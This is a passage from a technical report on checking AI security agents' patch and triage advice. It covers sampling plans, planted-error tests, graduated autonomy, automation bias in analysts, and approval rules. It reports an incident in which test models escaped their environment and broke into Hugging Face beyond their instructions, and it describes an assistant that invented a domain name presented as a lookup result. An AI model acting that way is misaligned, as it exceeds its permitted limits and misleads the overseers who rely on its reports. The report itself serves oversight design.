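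The sample therefore has to be unpredictable. Dodge's plan allows checking every tenth recommendation, but an attacker could exploit that pattern, or a regular schedule could coincide with it. If a scanner always lists ten servers in the same order, the team might check the same server every night and never check the other nine. It is safer to give each recommendation an independent one-in-ten chance of being checked.

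A sudden rise in errors is more likely than an all-knowing opponent. If the error rate jumps to 20% while the team is checking one recommendation in ten, each recommendation has a 2% chance of both containing an error and being checked. The chance that the team catches no errors in 100 recommendations is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

The formulas also assume a very long stream of items and immediate results. At a 2% error rate, the full-checking phase lasts 87 recommendations on average, so a team with 82 high-priority items from a scan could easily finish them before any sampling began. Some results also arrive late, such as a fault that shows up in the month-end invoices. If 200 more upgrades have gone ahead by then, returning to full checking comes too late for them.

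Statisticians have published many variations on Dodge's plan, and several fit security work better. In one from 1959, an inspector who finds a defect also checks the rest of the group it came from. A security team could likewise check the remaining recommendations that relied on the same advisory, which is useful when errors cluster. Another plan, from 1955, has several levels and reduces the sampling rate further after each good run. In a third, inspectors keep sampling after an isolated defect and return to full inspection only if another follows soon. This avoids constant switching, so it suits harmless errors such as a badly worded instruction, but an error that could take down a server should return the team to full checking at once.

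### Starting in observation-only mode

A new recommender has no track record, so it should begin without permission to change anything. In observation-only mode, it receives real scanner findings and alerts, and the organisation stores its recommendations while analysts work as usual. Its account permissions have to enforce this restriction, because a prompt instruction to "observe only" wouldn't stop an agent with an administrator's password from making changes if it made a mistake or was manipulated.

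The analysts should make their decisions before they see the model's advice. Otherwise, their agreement with the model might only mean that its advice was persuasive. When an analyst and the model disagree, someone else should compare both answers with the reference sources, preferably without knowing which answer came from the model, because the analyst may be wrong.

The length of the trial should depend more on the number of cases than on the calendar. Two weeks with 20 correct upgrades only put the error rate below 14%. The trial should include at least one month-end and one urgent vulnerability if the organisation wants to rely on the model in those situations.

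Replaying old tickets is a quicker way to collect cases, but the replay has to use the advisories as they stood on the day of each ticket. If the model has access to Apache's current page, it will avoid Log4j 2.15.0 because of flaws found after its release. A famous vulnerability may also be in the model's training data, so recent tickets about the organisation's own systems are better evidence than well-known cases.

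Observation can't show the effects of actions that nobody takes. If the model recommends isolating a laptop and the analysts don't do it, they won't learn what the isolation would have broken. The next stage should therefore be small and easy to undo, with a person approving each action.

### Test sets with planted errors

The decision formula requires d, the share of errors that a check catches. A team can't measure d from ordinary work because nobody knows how many errors the check missed. The team can estimate d by planting errors, as in the test of a verifier model, and counting how many the check finds.

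| Planted error | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|
| Version 4.8.0 of opencv-python, which doesn't exist | Package registry |
| The rejected record CVE-2026-51302 as the reason for an upgrade | Status in the CVE List |
| An upgrade to log4j-core 2.15.0 | Search for other flaws in the proposed version |
| A release for Java 8 on a Java 7 server | Platform requirements |
| An upgrade during the month-end invoice run | Change policy |
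| Upgrade instructions that omit the restart | Verifier model or human reviewer |

The set also needs correct recommendations that look wrong, such as advice to do nothing about CVE-2025-68161 on a Debian 11 server that has the backported fix. Without them, a check that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

As with clean records, if a check catches all 59 planted errors, we can be 95% confident that it catches more than 95% of errors of that kind. Each kind of error needs its own test, because catching 59 invented version numbers doesn't show that a lookup would also catch a missing restart step.

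Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors a check missed. Suppose the check catches 80% of the planted errors and, over the same period, finds eight real ones. If the real errors were equally hard to spot, there were about ten, and the check missed two. Real errors are often subtler than planted ones, so two is probably an underestimate.

The test set has to stay out of the prompt, the retrieval collection and any data the organisation uses to train the model. It also goes out of date, so the team should add every error that the checks miss in real use, along with a few similar cases to test whether the fix works beyond the original example.

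Some teams may want to plant errors in the live queue to test the checks under normal conditions. Weber and Taneja recommend this kind of test to find out whether reviewers are still paying attention. A separate control must then stop every planted recommendation before anyone carries it out, even if all the other checks approve it.

### When nothing broke

The simplest way for a system to learn is to raise its confidence after each change that works. The Zero-Touch system includes such a feedback loop, and it measures success with the health checks and second scan that follow each change.

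An upgrade to log4j-core 2.15.0 could pass both checks, and the system would then become more confident in a release that has another critical flaw. If it upgraded 50 servers this way, it would count 50 successes even though every recommendation was wrong.

Other bad advice can also leave everything working. An upgrade prompted by a false SQLite record may install without errors. A firewall rule that blocks an innocent address does no visible harm until someone needs to reach that address. Advice to do nothing about a real flaw looks right until an attack. People who audited the 122 cases that the Zero-Touch system had approved for automatic execution found five in which the action was harmless but not the best choice, such as an upgrade to a newer version than necessary.

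Failures can mislead the system in the opposite direction. If it treated a rollback caused by a temporary timeout as a sign of bad advice, it would learn to avoid sound patches.

The record therefore needs to show whether the change worked separately from whether the advice was right. The advice should be marked right, wrong or unknown. Only someone who has compared the claims with the reference sources should enter "right", and an unknown result shouldn't count towards the 299 clean cases. A random audit of apparently successful changes will find errors that triggered no alarm.

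An auditor should judge the advice against saved copies of the sources as they stood when the model gave it. If a vendor announces a new flaw a month after an upgrade, the organisation has more work to do, but the advice to upgrade wasn't wrong. The auditor should also wait until the relevant jobs have run, so an upgrade to the billing server stays "unknown" until the month-end invoices have gone out.

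Weber and Taneja's rules for promotion show how hard it is to turn feedback into a decision. They divide an agent's work into equal batches and measure the share of outputs that a person had to correct. To be promoted, the agent must have a correction rate that is both low and lower than it was three batches earlier. Taken literally, this rule excludes an agent that has never needed a correction, because its rate can't fall below zero. A low rate may also mean that reviewers have stopped looking carefully, as Weber and Taneja point out.

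### Graduated autonomy in security operations

Several organisations have published plans for giving security agents more independence in stages. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* names its four levels after jobs, and Gamut's *Agentic Trust Framework (ATF)* summarises what an agent may do at each level.

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Intern | Observe and report |
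| Junior | Recommend actions that a person must approve |
| Senior | Act within set limits and tell people afterwards |
| Principal | Act alone within an approved area, with people setting the strategy |

According to Agentic Trust's *Perspective*, another summary of the framework, an agent has to pass five tests to move up. They cover performance, security, business value, a clean incident record and approval from management. Business value is an odd test to include because it is a good reason to want an agent to act alone, but not evidence that it can do so safely.

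Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose five levels of autonomy, from manual to fully autonomous, and link them to the trust each SOC task requires. An agent could then have more freedom in monitoring than in incident response. They demonstrated the idea in a simulated network with an assistant built on ChatGPT. This shows how a team could organise the work, but a simulation can't show that the trust thresholds would be safe in a live SOC.

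Other frameworks are similar. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) has four stages, and progress through them depends on demonstrated reliability. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which is about running computer networks, also requires scheduled audits of repeated actions by systems that repair faults on their own. An agent that restarts the same service every night may be hiding a fault that somebody should fix, even though every restart succeeds.

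Governments also recommend introducing AI agents gradually. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and its partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance telling organisations to start with "clearly defined low-risk tasks", as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

There is very little direct evidence that any of this works. No published study appears to have followed a security team as it relaxed its checks and counted the errors that got through. The Zero-Touch pilot used fixed thresholds for four weeks, so it tested automation but not a gradual increase in autonomy. Weber and Taneja's pilot wasn't about security, used 40 to 60 prompts for each comparison and relied on a language model to score the answers. It measured answer quality and didn't test whether promotions were safe. Arifin and colleagues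 leave for future work both staged rollouts and the question of how far people should trust their system.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) described most real security tools as semi-automated and full autonomy as an aspiration. Products have since moved towards automatic action, but a customer can't tell from a vendor's autonomy setting when it is safe to use. For now, the case for graduated autonomy rests on statistics borrowed from factories and on the fact that small, reversible steps limit the damage from a mistake. Those are good reasons to proceed in stages, but they don't justify any particular threshold.

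### What cancels a clean record

A record is evidence only about the conditions in which the team collected it. When those conditions change, the team should restore the earlier level of checks for the affected work.

| Event | Why the old record is no longer enough | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, prompt or document collection | The errors may be different | Repeat the tests and return to full checking for every type of action |
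| A new type of asset | The team has no cases for it | Start that type in observation-only mode |
| A stale inventory | Claims about versions and presence rely on old data | Pause automatic changes on those machines until a new scan |
| A changed reference source | The same verdict may now mean something else | Retest the lookups and repeat them on pending work |
| A missed error | The checks were weaker than the record suggested | Return to full checking for that type and look for similar errors |

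A new model needs a full reset even if it is better on average, because it may be worse at the task that matters here. The Cloud Security Alliance framework, as summarized by Agentic Trust, has the same rule and also returns an agent to the Intern level after any critical incident. A supplier may also update a model without changing its name, so the team should record the exact version where the supplier provides one and regularly run a small test set to detect unannounced changes.

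The inventory needs an expiry date because it goes out of date with no visible sign. If 1% of servers changed in some relevant way each day, about 26% of the entries would be wrong after 30 days. A scan that was good enough for automatic upgrades when it was run may not be a month later. Machines that change often need more frequent scans.

A source can change while its web address and data format stay the same. In April 2026, NIST stopped routinely enriching every CVE record, and missing product lists became much more common in the NVD. A checker's good results from March were therefore poor evidence of how it would perform in May, even if every query still worked.

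After a missed error, the team first has to identify the kind of error. If a reviewer overlooked one wrong version in 299 cases, the team needs 174 more correct cases before the record again supports an error rate below 1%. If the lookup program was at fault, the team has to repair it and repeat the affected checks before counting any cases.

Resets should be automatic, but a named person should approve any return to lighter checking. If a program pauses upgrades by mistake, it causes some delay, and the delay formula shows when that delay becomes serious. Mistakenly restoring its own permissions could let it repeat a bad change on hundreds of machines before anyone noticed.

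Full checking after a reset takes a lot of staff time, which gives teams a reason to put off replacing a model. They can spread the work out by running the new model in observation-only mode beside the old one and giving both the same findings. The old model keeps its permissions until the new one has its own record, unless the team is replacing the old model because it made an error.

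## What human reviewers should approve and how well they catch errors

When the checks can't settle whether a recommendation is right, a person decides and may also get it wrong. People tend to accept a machine's advice even when it is mistaken, and they may overlook problems that the machine didn't flag. Researchers call this automation bias. An approval step is only useful if the reviewer has a real chance of spotting the error.

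### What practitioners say they do

Kholoosi, Le and Babar (2026), in *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed security practitioners between March and May 2025. They recruited through Freelancer.com, vetted candidates by profile and chat, and invited 94. They excluded seven of the 67 who completed the survey because their answers looked AI-generated or poor. The remaining 60 worked in 27 countries, and 51 of them had used AI tools to find, assess, repair or report vulnerabilities.

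Of those 51, 80% said AI mainly gave them recommendations that a person still had to review. Another 14% said it supplemented their existing methods without directly affecting decisions, and 6% used it to automate decisions with little oversight. The researchers also asked how people checked a language model's output and sorted the technical checks into three groups.

| Check | Mentions | Example |
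|---|---|---|
| Standards and authoritative sources | 18 | Compare the advice with OWASP or NIST guidance |
| Other tools and models | 17 | Run a code scanner such as SonarQube |
| Isolated testing | 17 | Try to reproduce the flaw in a sandbox |

These checks serve different purposes. Reviewers can use a general security standard to confirm that a fix follows good practice, but not that log4j-core 2.25.5 exists. As with the SQLite tests, a failed demonstration doesn't rule out a real flaw, so one respondent went too far in saying that a flaw the team can't reproduce in a sandbox is "a false positive".

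All of this is self-reported. Nobody watched the respondents work or counted the errors they caught, and people may describe their best habits rather than their usual ones. One respondent admitted that he trusted output "in some limited way" if it made sense to him. The sample may also under-represent large regulated companies, since all the respondents came from a freelancing site.

### What analysts miss when they see the machine's verdict

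In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product on 167 professional security analysts. The experiment is a good one, although it concerns phishing emails rather than upgrades. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, and earned more for fast and accurate work.

Bono randomly assigned the analysts to groups. One group of 52 worked without AI, and another of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read its reasons. Bono told them that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time. Every queue included a harmful email that the agent supposedly considered safe and a harmless one that it supposedly considered malicious, with plausible reasons for both verdicts.

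| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, verdict shown | Analysts wrong, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Not malicious (planted error) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmful | Malicious | 12% | 18% |

The differences in the first and third rows are statistically significant. Correct reassurance cut false alarms by more than half, while wrong reassurance nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed an attack. A wrong "malicious" verdict made little difference.

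The order of the emails may explain part of the first result. Analysts with the agent saw the supposedly malicious emails first and the planted harmful one later, among 19 harmless ones, while the control group saw all the emails in random order. A third group of 59 saw the emails in the agent's order but without its verdicts. Including that group could separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but the main comparison leaves it out.

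Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono supports this because analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway. His figures also support showing analysts the email without the agent's verdict. If the agent clears 1,000 emails and is right about 950 of them, it misses 50 harmful ones.

| Who checks the 1,000 emails | Harmful emails missed | Harmless emails flagged |
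|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 23 | 133 |
| Analysts who don't see the verdict | 9 | 333 |

Hiding the verdict would help reviewers catch about 14 more harmful emails but cause 200 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile for a finance director's mailbox but not for every mailbox in the company.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a field study in a university SOC, covers 108 tickets from April to July 2026 for which an AI assistant gathered evidence and drafted a report. Analysts reused at least some of the draft in 98 tickets. In 34, they deleted the assistant's proposed action, often because they knew the network better. For example, many of the alerts for which the assistant's assessment was uncertain involved a tunnelling service that is normal on a network full of students' devices.

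The analysts never added an action that the assistant had not proposed. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so it is unclear whether any of them needed an additional action. The phishing trial is clearer evidence of the risk of missed threats, because wrong reassurance swayed the analysts much more than false alarms did.

### Effort, time pressure and explanations

Experiments in other fields help explain these errors, though the error rates they found may not apply to security work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions already filled in. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A review form that requires one click to approve but a written justification to reject could have the same effect.

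Time pressure may make errors worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assisted assessments, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one 38 times, or about 7%, and a wrong judgement to a correct one 29 times. The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right, so the 7% isn't the share of wrong advice that the experts accepted. Under time pressure, the rate of changes from correct to wrong stayed about the same, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth.

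Training and a stake in the result seem to help reviewers catch errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. After adjustment for age, practice scores and experience with AI, the odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower at West Point. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for the bias is much weaker among experts doing realistic tasks. But Bono's analysts were professionals doing a realistic task for performance pay, and almost half of them missed the planted attack.

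Explanations can increase people's over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, according to earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For example, a reviewer can check a line from Apache's advisory with the version range highlighted in seconds, whereas a fluent paragraph about why an upgrade is safe may only make the reviewer more confident.

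The evidence on alert fatigue is less precise. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) cites interviews and similar studies that link high alert volumes to worse decisions, but says there are few experiments on how confidence displays affect analysts' decisions. So nobody can say with much confidence how many approvals an analyst can handle in a day before quality falls. A team can measure this itself by planting errors at different times in a shift.

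### Which actions need approval

Approval should depend mainly on what happens if the action is wrong and whether anyone can undo it.

| Action | Approval needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete data or logs, or wipe a machine | Every time | Nobody can fully undo it |
| Upgrade or restart a production-critical server | Every time | An outage costs far more than a review |
| Grant access, disable a service account or reset KRBTGT | Every time | A mistake could let an attacker in or lock many people out |
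| Act on an essential claim with the verdict "not found" | Every time, once a person has investigated | The missing fact could change the decision |
| Close a serious alert or leave a critical flaw unfixed | Every time | If this is wrong, nothing visibly breaks |
| Lock an ordinary staff account for an hour | A person approves the rule in advance | It is easy to undo, and delay could cost more |
| Upgrade a disposable test container after all lookups pass | No | A failure is cheap |
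| Search logs, look up records or draft a ticket | No | It changes nothing on the affected systems |

Many approval policies would omit the row about closing alerts, because closing an alert doesn't look like taking action. But the phishing trial suggests that reviewers need the most help with these decisions. For minor alerts, reviewing a random sample of closures is probably enough.

A manager's approval can't supply a missing fact, such as whether the billing server has a second copy of log4j-core. The review screen should have no "approve anyway" button when a reference source contradicts an essential claim. A reviewer who thinks the source is wrong can correct the data, with evidence, and run the checks again. In an emergency, a senior person may need to override a block, but that should be a separate procedure that leaves a record.

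### What official guidance covers

Government guidance supports similar rules, but none of it is specifically about checking vulnerability advice. The broadest is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance published in May for people who develop, sell and operate AI agents in general. It recommends human approval for actions that have a high impact or where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

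The same guidance suggests approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by several agents and a person for high-stakes ones. Language models often make the same mistakes, so approval by several agents gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice on 24 July that deals more directly with cyber defence. The notice, for government and businesses of all sizes, recommends approval points for higher-risk activities and the ability to reverse an agent's actions where necessary. Like the May guidance, it recommends increasing an agent's autonomy gradually.

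Industrial systems have their own guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and power grids. This voluntary guidance advises owners and operators of critical infrastructure to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, and to put recommendations from more passive systems through their existing change process. A water company could apply it to a pump controller, but its billing server would normally be out of scope.

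### What the reviewer should see

A review screen should help reviewers quickly find reasons to reject a recommendation. For example, if a model recommends upgrading Log4j on the billing server and the live search finds a copy that isn't in the inventory, the screen should make that mismatch easy to see.

| Part of the screen | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Upgrade log4j-core and log4j-api from 2.14.1 to 2.25.5 on billing-01 |
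| Claim to decide | The upgrade will replace every vulnerable copy |
| Source passage | Inventory, 20 November: one copy, in the billing application |
| Contradiction | Live search, 24 November: a second copy, in the invoice export tool |
| Affected hosts | billing-01, and the web shop that sends it orders |
| Way back | Restore the old files and restart, 12 minutes in rehearsal; invoices are in a separate database |
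| Choices | Approve, reject or ask for more evidence |

A lookup has already confirmed that 2.25.5 exists, so the reviewer can focus on whether to upgrade the export tool at the same time. That depends on who maintains the tool and whether it works with the new version. The design should show the contradiction near the top and can put the complete list of passed checks behind a link.

A program should copy the source passage from the saved record, because a model could invent a quotation. Analysts at the university SOC were reluctant to use the assistant's text summaries of lookups, even when the summaries were correct. The researchers then added screenshots of the original pages, which the assistant's text-only model could not have made up. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of the next 105 tickets, and used the assistant much more.

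In one ticket, the assistant invented a suspicious domain name. The text looked like the result of a real lookup, and the analyst discovered the error only by asking where the name had come from. If every claim on the screen must link to its source, reviewers can spot this kind of invention immediately because the link is missing. However, a screenshot shows only that the page exists, and the false SQLite records would have produced genuine screenshots.

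The screen also needs to keep the assistant's uncertainty visible. In 26 of the 108 tickets, analysts deleted the assistant's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. They may have had good reasons, but someone reading the ticket later would not know the assistant had been unsure. The system should store the original verdict beside the final one.

### Independent answers, second approvers and expiry dates

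For the most important decisions, the reviewer should answer before seeing the machine's recommendation. The screen could show the installed version, the advisories and the affected hosts, ask which release to install and whether tonight is suitable, and show the recommendation only after the reviewer has saved an answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists answering first among the methods that reduce over-reliance.

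Having reviewers make their own estimates first doesn't fully prevent them from giving up correct answers. The medical experts did this and still gave up 38 correct estimates. If a reviewer changes an answer to match the machine's, the form should require them to identify the piece of evidence that justified the change. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it suits high-impact changes and a random sample of alerts that the machine recommends closing.

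A second approver helps most when they know something the first doesn't. For the billing server, a security analyst can judge the flaw and the application's owner can judge the risk to invoicing. If two reviewers each miss 46% of a given kind of error, and their misses are independent, both will miss about 21%. The real figure is likely to be higher because people often miss the same errors. It could be close to 46% if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and assumes the advice has already been checked, so neither should see the other's answer before giving their own.

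Each approval should cover only the fields shown on the screen. Permission to install 2.25.5 on billing-01 doesn't extend to 2.26.1 or to another server. An approval should expire at the end of the planned maintenance window, or earlier if a reference record or the server changes.

Temporary actions need different kinds of time limits. If permission to isolate a laptop ends after four hours, the system shouldn't automatically reconnect a machine that may still be infected. It should alert a person before the deadline and keep the laptop isolated until someone decides whether to reconnect it. It is safer to let a block end automatically when it covers an outside address that customers might need.

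### How many hours review takes

The Zero-Touch study sent 158 of its 350 cases to a person for review, each with a draft, and left another 70 for full analysis. If, for illustration, a review takes ten minutes and a full analysis takes an hour, the reviews would take about 26 hours in total and the full analyses 70.

| | 350 cases | 1,050 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews at 10 minutes | 158 (26 hours) | 474 (79 hours) |
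| Full analyses at 60 minutes | 70 (70 hours) | 210 (210 hours) |
| **Total** | **96 hours** | **289 hours** |

A team of four people who each have 30 hours a week for this work can handle 350 cases a week with some time to spare. If the volume triples, the team's backlog grows by 169 hours a week. To keep up by working faster, the team would have to cut reviews to about four minutes and full analyses to 25 minutes.

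Even automating all the short reviews would save 79 hours and leave 210 hours of full analysis, still far more than the team has time for. The difficult cases take most of the time and are the least suitable for automation.

Grouping similar cases is more promising. If 30 servers have the same package, version and owner, one person can review the upgrade once and approve it for all of them. If each decision covered three cases on average, reviewing the tripled volume would again take about 96 hours. The servers have to be alike in every way that affects the upgrade, and the upgrade should start on a few of them, because a mistaken approval affects every server in the group.

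The assumption of ten minutes per review is uncertain. In the university SOC, the three most active analysts using the assistant had median ticket-closing times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, including interruptions. If the 158 reviews took that long, the total for all 350 cases would range from 90 to 124 hours, and the team would already be overloaded at the upper end. At ten minutes per review, having a second person approve all 158 would add 26 hours, compared with about three hours for only the 20 riskiest.

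### Should human approval be mandatory?

Some people argue that only autonomous fixing can keep up with AI-assisted discovery and attack, partly because of the workload. Arifin and colleagues write that security teams already discover vulnerabilities faster than they can repair them. AI is also improving at attack. The Australian notice followed an OpenAI test in which models found a previously unknown flaw, used it to get out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A fix that waits overnight for approval may come too late to stop an attacker like that.

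Others draw the opposite lesson from the same incident, because those agents exceeded their instructions while trying to complete a task. The incident shows why a capable agent with administrator access needs limits it can't remove. But OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, so it doesn't show how a security product would normally behave. Even Arifin and colleagues keep a person in charge of risky changes. CISA adds in its industrial guidance that regular involvement keeps staff in practice for emergencies, when they may have to work without the AI.

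Tests of automated alert handling give some support to both automation and human review. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model closed about 90% of false alarms but also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it had seen evidence of an attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that a redesigned agent cut the share of missed attacks on a benchmark from 40.4% to 3.1%. The agent's developers still recommend human review for high-impact decisions. The benchmark had no human participants, so it can't show whether analysts would have done better.

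An organisation can start by measuring how much of the delay comes from approval. If an upgrade is installed 12 days after disclosure and only four hours of that was spent waiting for approval, automatic approval would remove little of the exposure. If approval took six days, the case for automation is much stronger, though hiring another reviewer might also solve the problem.

A randomised trial would provide better evidence. A program would randomly assign recommendations that pass the same lookups to either automatic execution or human approval. The researchers would compare attacks during the wait for approval, outages, wrong changes and staff time for each type of action. They would need about 4,700 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in outages from 1% to 0.5% of changes, so several organisations would probably have to pool their results.

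Until someone runs such a trial, the two sides can agree that reversible containment during an attack, and routine upgrades on machines where a failure would do little harm, can run under a rule that a person approved in advance. They can also agree that a person should still approve production upgrades, permanent deletions and actions involving powerful accounts, because the Zero-Touch pilot didn't test automatic changes on live production systems.
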